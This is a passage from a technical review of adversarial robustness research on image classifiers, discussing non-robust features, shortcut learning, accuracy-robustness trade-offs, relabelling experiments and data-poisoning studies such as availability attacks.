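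| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Statistically ideal use of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |

After scaling, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90. An attack lowers these to $-0.95$ and $0.84$, respectively.

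A learner that maximises accuracy uses the weak features because ignoring them would lower its accuracy by almost five percentage points. In the ideal classifier, the strong feature contributes log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, while the weak features together typically contribute 18, so they outweigh the strong one almost every time they disagree. This is nearly the opposite of the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found. Averaging the features would have protected their networks, because each feature separated the classes by a wide margin, but here the attacker can move each weak feature by more than the distance it puts between the classes.

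Which feature is easier to attack also depends on the norm. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the strong feature would be the easier target, because an attacker could flip it with a length just over 1 but would typically need a length of $0.03 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 3$ to flip the average.

A cue can also be fragile even when it predicts the class well. Ilyas and colleagues study two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. A feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is as informative as one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero, but their weights are 1 and 10. Reversing the sign of the first feature's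 typical value takes a change of 2, while the second takes a change of only 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, adversarial training learns the true means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}\,,$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The classifier then treats every direction as noisier than it is, which matters most where the true variance is small. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the two weights become 0.84 and 0.73, so the fragile feature no longer dominates.

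### When a weak cue is a shortcut

The weak features in the weak-cue task are shortcuts only if the intended rule excludes them, and the training data do not determine whether it does. Suppose the label is a disease, the strong feature is a visible lesion, and the weak features are thousands of slight changes in the image of the surrounding tissue. If the disease causes these changes, a classifier that adds them up is doing good diagnosis. If the hospital's scanner causes them, the classifier is using the same kind of shortcut as the pneumonia classifier. The mathematics and the attack are the same in both cases.

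The same ambiguity affects the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, by its own definition, Tsipras and colleagues' attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In a two-feature version of the task, suppose an input of class $+1$ happens to have a strong feature of $-1$. Once the attacker makes the other feature negative too, all the evidence favours class $-1$, and it is hard to say why the label should still be $+1$. Similarly, in the version with 10,000 features, an ideal observer who knew how the data arose but didn't know about the attack would typically give odds of more than three million to one in favour of the wrong label. The attacked input counts as an adversarial example only if something outside the data, such as human judgement, fixes its true label.

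### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the weak-cue task it must. Let $p$ be the reliability of the strong feature and $e$ a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean, the accuracy of any classifier under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

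The bound follows from comparing two groups of inputs. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and an accurate classifier must follow the weak ones. After the attack, 95% of inputs show the same contradiction, but with the labels reversed. The classifier gets one of these right only where it would get the matching ordinary input wrong, and these attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the ordinary inputs they match. The bound applies to every classifier, so more training data cannot remove it.

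They also analyse training a linear classifier on this task, and prove two results for when the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 0.04 for 10,000 features). Minimising an ordinary loss gives a classifier with more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Minimising the adversarial loss gives a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has accuracy $p$ both on clean inputs and under attack.

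Real images show a similar pattern, up to a point. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when the training set was large. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. Its measurements suggest that images of different classes are so rarely close enough to force a choice between the two that no such images appear in the benchmark test sets. This is good evidence that some function is both accurate and robust on those images, but weaker evidence that a network could learn it from a limited training set.

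The trade-off still appears in recent work. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on five sets of small medical images. A strong set of attacks, limited to changes of 4/255 of the pixel range, reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to almost zero, while adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%. They also tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, compression and altered contrast. The results for two of the sets, with accuracy averaged over the classes, were as follows.

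| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides), clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images in all five sets and raised accuracy on corrupted images in four. The second result is non-circular evidence about the shortcut explanation because nobody designed the corruptions to fool a network. If adversarial training works by suppressing non-robust features, then those features also fail under ordinary corruption, as shortcuts do. The evidence is limited because noise, blur and compression disturb fine pixel patterns much as an attack does. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test natural shifts, such as images from an independent source, and that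 training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap.

### Networks that miss a robust solution

No classifier for the weak-cue task is both accurate and robust, so the training method is hardly to blame. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study data for which a network that is both accurate and robust does exist, and prove that ordinary training does not find it.

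Their data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has one label, a centre $\mu_j$ at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every direction. The clusters must satisfy

$$k\left(\max_{i\neq j}|\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1}{10}.$$

Roughly, an example's total overlap with examples from all the other clusters must be at most a tenth of its overlap with another example from its own cluster. This limits the number of clusters and makes their centres nearly orthogonal. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, and each label must cover a fixed share of the clusters.

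The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss becomes small enough, the network approaches a limit that, with high probability, classifies new examples correctly. But a perturbation of length at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its answer on almost all of them. Another network with the same architecture is equally accurate and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. As $k$ grows, the trained network becomes less robust relative to this one, however many hidden units it has.

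The robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, with a threshold that keeps it off except near that cluster. Only one unit is active around any example, so an attacker has to overcome that unit. A linear classifier can also solve the task by adding up all the centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label. However, it responds to movement along all $k$ centres at once, so an attacker can combine small movements along each. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 exactly orthogonal, almost noiseless clusters, a perturbation of length 10 is enough to flip the linear classifier, while the robust network's output does not reach zero until the perturbation has a length of 50.

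Most of the proof shows that the trained network behaves like the linear classifier. It uses an earlier theorem that gradient flow leads such networks towards solutions that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, measured over the network's weights. Under these conditions, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training examples. Frei and colleagues show that all clusters have similar influence on these sums. The units that favour a class therefore have large components along all of its clusters, so a small step along every centre changes the output quickly. The same perturbation, with its sign chosen by class, fools every network that training could reach. Researchers observe similar effects in practice, where one perturbation can work on many inputs and a perturbation made for one network often fools others.

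The theorem supports the view that ordinary training causes adversarial weakness, but gives little support to the view that shortcuts cause it. All the cluster centres are legitimate evidence of the label, and no feature becomes misleading when conditions change. The weakness comes from how the network combines this evidence. One could call the summing rule a shortcut because it is simpler than checking each cluster separately, but the only evidence against it in this setting is that it fails under attack.

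The data are also much simpler than photographs. The condition on the clusters means that a linear classifier can separate the classes, which it generally cannot do with the pixels of ordinary photographs. Photographs of different objects share colours, edges and backgrounds, so they are far from orthogonal. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate. The theorem also describes the limit of endless training, which can be far from the network that a developer uses, as the logistic regression example showed.

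### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the weakness in the clustered setting depends on the ReLU. Their data have $K$ subclasses with orthogonal centres of length 1, and each of the two classes contains several subclasses. They replace the output of a hidden unit with weights $w$ by

$$\frac{\left[\max(0,\langle x,w\rangle)\right]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

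For $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For larger $p$ and an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

This could change what the network learns. For example, in a class with 25 subclasses, a unit that points along the average of the subclass centres has a cosine of 0.2 with each centre. If its weights have length 1, an ordinary ReLU outputs 0.2 on each subclass, or 5 in total, while a unit that points at a single centre outputs only 1 in total. Early training favours the larger total, so units turn towards the average. With $p = 3$, the averaging unit outputs $0.2^3 = 0.008$ on each subclass, or 0.2 in total, which is less than the single-centre unit's total of 1, so pointing at a single centre becomes better.

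The classifier built from average directions can be fooled by a perturbation slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$. The one built from single centres withstands almost any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$, which is half the distance between two centres. With $K = 100$ subclasses, the limits are 0.1 and 0.71.

Min and Vidal state in their abstract that training produces the robust network, but their theorem covers only classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust on real datasets. If the conjecture is right, the same data and nearly the same training can produce a fragile or a robust network, depending on the activation function. The robust network would not need to give up any misleading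 cue, since both classifiers use the same centres.

### A few strong patches and many weak ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, come closer to the shortcut explanation. In their model, an image consists of many patches. A few contain the robust feature of the class with a large coefficient $\alpha$, like the ears of a cat. The rest contain a non-robust feature with a small coefficient $\beta$, about as faint as the noise, like traces of fur texture in a background. The attacker's budget is roughly $\beta$, which is enough to replace the non-robust feature of one class with that of another but much too small to hide a robust feature. The model assumes that $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$ and that, for some $\tau \ge 3$,

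$$\sum_{\text{robust patches}} \alpha^\tau \;\ll\; \sum_{\text{non-robust patches}} \beta^\tau .$$

Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way mainly learns the non-robust features, and that perturbations along those features fool it. Adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. Both kinds of feature identify the class, so the network could have classified the data accurately using only the robust ones. The theorem therefore connects the first two steps of the shortcut explanation for one set of features, showing that ordinary training makes the network rely on cues it does not need and that those cues make it easy to fool. Whether the cues are shortcuts depends on whether faint texture is part of what the label means.

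The result depends heavily on the inequality. Near zero, the network's smoothed ReLU grows as the cube of its input, so early in training each patch affects the weights in proportion to the cube of its coefficient. The inequality guarantees that the non-robust patches dominate then. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, one robust patch has as much effect as 1,000 non-robust ones, so an image with a single robust patch would need far more than 1,000 non-robust ones. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. The model also assumes that all features are orthogonal, whereas real textures and shapes overlap. Li and Li report that experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers agree with the theory, which suggests that the effect may occur without such an extreme imbalance.

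In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked for the same pattern in a simulation where a small network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four settings for how often features were active. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those settings, so the attacks must have caused the loss there. However, the planted features differed only in size, and leaving out a strong one adds about 900 times as much squared error as leaving out a weak one. The task also had no class labels, so although the experiment shows that adversarial training discards weak features, it doesn't show that it discards misleading ones.

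## Experiments on whether adversarial perturbations carry predictive features

In the theoretical models, researchers built the non-robust features into the data. To find out whether real photographs also contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues created altered training sets from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered ones.

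### Filtering non-robust features out of the training set

The team started with an adversarially trained network and tried to build a training set containing only the features this network used. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $g$ gives the activations of the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The starting image had no systematic connection with that label, so anything in it that the robust network ignored should not help to predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way, without attacks.

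| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Images built from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Images built from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

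These are accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test images, and the budgets limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller-budget attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so adversarial weakness depends partly on which features the data contain. No other experiment on natural images comes as close to removing a suspected shortcut and testing whether the weakness disappears too.

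The weakness didn't go away completely. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on the constructed images. Under the smaller attack, its accuracy was 77.3% on those training images, 62.5% on new images constructed the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. So some of the robustness doesn't carry over to new images, and some is lost because real photographs differ from the constructed ones.

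The procedure also resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The new network may therefore have gained some robustness by imitating the robust network, not only because certain features were missing. It can't have copied the robust network's weights, because the result was the same when the two had different architectures.

### Learning from attacked images with the wrong labels

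For their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set in which only non-robust features would help a network on ordinary test images. It had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and use PGD to make the network answer with that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.
3. Label the attacked image with the target class.
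4. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, the target labels were random. In the other, each target was the next class in the list, so every deer was labeled "dog". To a person, almost all the labels in the first version and all the labels in the second look wrong.

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
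|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original classes. The CIFAR-10 result also held on a separately collected set of test images, where the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

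The fixed version gives the stronger evidence. A network that relied on the visible objects in this training set would learn to call a deer a dog, and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class. It gave the shifted answer, such as "dog" for a deer, on only 16.2% of test images.

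When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct answer on 5.8% of the test images and the shifted answer on 65.5%. The effect therefore requires perturbations from a network that responds to non-robust features, and perturbing and relabelling images is not enough to produce it.

The fixed version also rules out the mixed features that Goh described in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), which combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. An attack would reverse only the fragile part, so the new network would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

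The experiment shows that non-robust features are enough for a network to classify many images correctly. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when it can also learn from correctly labelled robust features. The attack pushes the non-robust features as far towards the target class as the perturbation limit allows, which may make them easier to learn than they are in natural photographs.

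### Whether robust features leak into the perturbations

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper and its authors' replies. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features.

Suppose that a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that an attacker can change it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. The attack then adds 0.1 to the feature in every image labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which creates a weak correlation. A new network that learns this correlation will do very well on unaltered images, where the feature is ten times larger than the attacker's change, but the feature it has learned is a robust one.

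This can't happen with fixed targets. In a two-class version, every cat gets the label "dog", and the attack lowers the cat's feature value only from 1 to 0.9. The feature is still associated with the wrong label, so a network that uses it will fail on ordinary images.

Goh tested for this leakage using the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier. A linear model limited to these features scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the fixed version. The matching total for the random version is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Leakage could therefore account for more than a third of the accuracy in the random version, and Goh notes that nonlinear robust features might reveal more leakage. The 6.8% is below chance, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most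 of the accuracy in the fixed version.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that leakage is possible and say it was one reason for creating the fixed version. They also respond to Eric Wallace, who had trained networks on clean images that another network had mislabelled. For example, a moderately accurate network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

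Wallace's experiments show that wrong labels can carry useful information even when the images are unperturbed, which makes the relabelling result less surprising but doesn't refute it. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, the new network could succeed on ordinary images only if the features it learned from the old network were useful there. Distillation explains how the new network got these features, but not why they predict the right class.

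### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) poses the most serious challenge. It describes an attack that fools one network without adding patterns that other networks recognise. PGD may add such patterns as a side effect. For example, if planes usually appear against blue skies, using PGD to make a network label a dog as a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer.

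To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ on the same task from different random starts. The attack moves the image in the direction

$$-\left(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\right).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed version of the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The maximum-change budget was 8/255 of the pixel range, and the Euclidean budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

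| Attack and norm | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a newly trained network | Trained on the attacks: correct answers | Trained on the attacks: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum change | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum change | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

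The new attack fooled its intended network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on the resulting images learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels, so it misclassified almost every ordinary image. These perturbations exploit flaws specific to one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

A toy dataset shows how such flaws can arise. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The data contain no weak predictive cue for an attacker to exploit. A linear rule based on brightness withstands very large perturbations, and a convolutional network was also robust after one pass through the training data. The network was then trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. After that, changing each pixel by only 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, reversed its answer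 on almost every test image. Nakkiran attributes this to the wrong labels, because memorising one requires the output to change sharply around that image.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs will not be enough to make networks robust. They also point out that attacks that fool other networks are the ones that new networks can learn from. Ilyas and colleagues had already found that, of five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they neither fool other networks nor help new ones to learn.

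Engstrom and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that if PGD leaked only small traces of predictive features, a network trained on the fixed version would mainly follow the visible objects. The network did not do so in their own experiment, but in Nakkiran's replication with the maximum-change budget, it gave the shifted answer, which follows the visible objects, more often than the correct one. Which features a network relies on seems to depend on details such as the attack and the architecture. Even so, an accuracy of 23.7% is far more than robust features could explain, because in the fixed version they lead to the wrong answer.

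### Features that help only one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to calling these patterns useful. They tested the patterns with three methods that learn from images without class labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

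Non-robust features helped networks trained on labels but were of little use under these other methods, while robust and natural features remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning shortcuts for one way of learning.

"Shortcut" has a different sense here from the earlier one, because the training method changed and the conditions under which the network has to work did not. A feature's correlation with the label in the data doesn't depend on how a network is trained. The finding is better evidence about availability, since it suggests that networks extract these patterns easily when the patterns help predict the training labels and much less easily otherwise. It therefore weakens the idea that non-robust features are general-purpose properties of images, but it doesn't show that they fail on new data.

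Li and colleagues also found that networks trained by these methods on robust features alone were still largely vulnerable to a strong set of attacks. They suggest that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust.

### Separating the two kinds of attack

The *Distill* exchange left open how many ordinary adversarial examples use predictive features and how many are bugs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated the proportions. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and data but different random starts. They then compared the four networks' average output $\tilde f$ on the original and the attacked image:

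$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

Here $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond to the perturbation, so it is probably a bug. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10.

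| Budget (maximum change) | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: share of bugs | Adversarially trained network: accuracy | Adversarially trained network: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

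Most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, while nearly all of those at 8/255 changed features that the other networks also used. However, these shares describe only the attacks that PGD finds. Also at 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled an ordinary network on 98.6% of images, using perturbations that did not affect other networks. An attacker who could no longer exploit predictive features might therefore exploit bugs instead.

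Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs are fragile. They took images attacked with Nakkiran's method and applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network returned to the correct answer on about 86% of them. After the same changes, it still gave the attacker's label to about 95% of images attacked with ordinary PGD.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average Euclidean change needed to alter the features that the networks shared stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This is strong evidence that adversarial weakness has a second cause, because the method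 reduced the bugs but left the non-robust features in place.

Crawford and colleagues then returned to the training set built from a robust network. An ordinary network trained on their version of it scored 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Bugs made up less than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255, too few to explain the gap, so the new network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a training set can't easily contain only the robust kind. They therefore reject Li and colleagues' suggestion that robust features are insufficient. In their view, nobody has yet made a network use only robust features just by changing its training data.

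The score assumes that a perturbation that affects several networks has changed a real feature of the data. But networks with the same architecture and training method could also share flaws, which the score would count as features. The relabelling results provide some support for the assumption. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on ordinary attacks with fixed targets reached 33.4% accuracy on clean images, while one trained on the attacks designed not to transfer reached 7.8%.

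### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on their five sets of medical images, using random targets and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The networks trained on the relabelled images did clearly better than chance on all five. The average accuracy over the classes was 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on the two-class pneumonia set, compared with 50%. The result held when they doubled the budget.

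Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may explain some of this accuracy, but they probably aren't the main explanation. When Mouton and colleagues tested the same networks on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on four of the five sets. Judging by the adversarially trained networks, accuracy based on robust features should have fallen less.

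The drop is further evidence that non-robust features, like shortcuts, fail under ordinary corruption. The pneumonia set is an exception, because the network trained on its relabelled images also did well on the corrupted ones.

### Clean images that only the robust network gets right

If non-robust features are imperfect cues, they should sometimes mislead a network even without an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tested this by comparing an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 unaltered images of the ImageNet validation set. On 5,002 images (10.0%), only the ordinary network was right, and on 2,140 (4.3%), only the robust one was. They call the second group "jammed". Across 17 robust networks with various architectures and budgets, jammed images made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the validation set.

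To test whether fine detail caused the errors, Zhang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from each image, leaving only broader patterns. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7% on images that it alone had previously classified correctly. Fine detail seems to help the ordinary network classify some images and cause errors on others.

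The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect because of how Zhang and colleagues selected the images. The ordinary network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so its accuracy on them can only go up when the images change. Many may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where any small change can change the prediction. The effect of cropping 2% from the edges also suggests this. In one run, the crop removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed group and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness moves between images without disappearing, but random variation near a class boundary would produce much the same result.

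Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail of jammed images onto other pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combined images received the jammed image's wrong label. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its original picture. This casts doubt on whether the jamming signals are non-robust features as defined by Ilyas and colleagues, for whom a feature must correlate with the label across the whole dataset. The overall count is a stronger result. Ordinary training gains 5,002 images and loses 2,140, so whatever distinguishes the two networks helps more often than it hurts on ordinary test data.

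### Planted signals

Other evidence comes from data poisoning, in which someone adds a known signal to the training images. Nakkiran noted that the relabelling result implies one such attack. If someone perturbs every training image slightly towards the next class but keeps the correct labels, a network trained on these images will often classify cats as birds and dogs as deer.

Availability attacks add imperceptible perturbations to a dataset to prevent anyone from training a useful network on it. "Availability" here refers to the data, not to features. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu (2021) found that a linear classifier could almost perfectly sort the perturbations by class. To test whether this property makes the attacks work, Yu generated artificial perturbations that a linear classifier could separate, without using the earlier attack methods. These harmed training as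 much as the earlier perturbations and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs such perturbed data using only linear classifiers.

These results fit the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found. A network that could have learned to recognize the objects instead learned a linear signal too faint for people to see, and it failed on test images that lacked the signal. Relying on such a faint signal should also make a network easy to fool, because an attacker can add another class's signal just as invisibly. Yu's experiments measured the loss of accuracy on clean images, not this kind of attack.

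In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and value for all the images of a class. Networks given standard training on these images did little better than untrained ones on clean test images. A ResNet-18 given adversarial training scored 10.6%, close to chance. Adversarial training still reached 83.0% when the training images were altered by an earlier method that spreads small changes over the whole image.

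The difference probably arises because the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Small changes are enough to erase or reverse a faint signal spread over many pixels, so during adversarial training the network learns not to rely on such a signal. But the attacker can't undo a large change to a single pixel, so the network can safely rely on that pixel.

Planted signals are extreme cases because they predict the training labels perfectly, which few natural cues do. They show that a network can rely on an invisible or trivial cue instead of the object itself, but not how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

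### When a predictive pattern counts as a shortcut

Even the fixed version of the relabelling experiment doesn't show that the features it detects are shortcuts. The clustered data of Frei and colleagues are a counterexample. In the earlier example with 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 20 along the linear classifier's weights exactly reverses its output. If we perturb every training example this way and swap the two labels, the original classifier fits all the new labels. A new linear classifier trained on this altered data will learn the same rule and classify the unaltered examples correctly.

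The relabelling experiment would therefore succeed even though every cluster centre is legitimate evidence of the class. Superposition could also let perturbations carry information about the class.

For photographs, then, the experiments support a narrower version of the second link than the joint claim needs. Ordinary networks respond to predictive patterns that small perturbations can reverse, which is enough to make the networks easy to fool. Calling those patterns shortcuts requires further evidence that they fail when conditions change, and the best evidence so far comes from the corrupted medical images. Such patterns are also not the only cause of adversarial weakness, since Nakkiran's black and white images contained no misleading cue.

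## Cases where shortcut reliance and adversarial vulnerability come apart

The patterns that new networks learned from relabelled images are too faint for people to see, but the best-known shortcuts, such as the grass around a cow or a hospital's metal token, are easy to see. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) treat these as two partly overlapping weaknesses. Brittle features are mostly imperceptible statistical artefacts, while shortcuts connect things a person could name. Texture falls in between, since people can see it but rarely classify by it. If both weaknesses come from the same tendency, a training method that reduces one should usually reduce the other.

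Visible shortcuts can also make a network easy to fool with attacks other than small perturbations. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect whether a street scene contained a car, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. They then trained a second network that classifies small patches separately, and searched for patches that it scored as strong evidence of a car although they showed something else, such as rubbish bins or a kerb. Copying these patches to other places in the same picture significantly affected the first network's answers. Pasting a patch changes the picture visibly, by more than a small perturbation budget would allow.

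### A causal argument for a common origin

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations. They divide the causes of an image $X$ into content $C$, which determines the label $Y$, and style $S$, which covers everything else. Content and style are independent overall, but they become correlated once the image is known. For example, a blurred grey shape might be an elephant on a clear day or a car in fog. Learning that the day was foggy makes the elephant less likely, even though fog and elephants have no general connection.

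A network can use such correlations to predict the label. Zhang, Gong and colleagues split the prediction into two factors for each style $s$:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s).$$

An imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so they conclude that attacks work through the association between style and label. A network that has learned this association from natural images fails when an attacker changes it.

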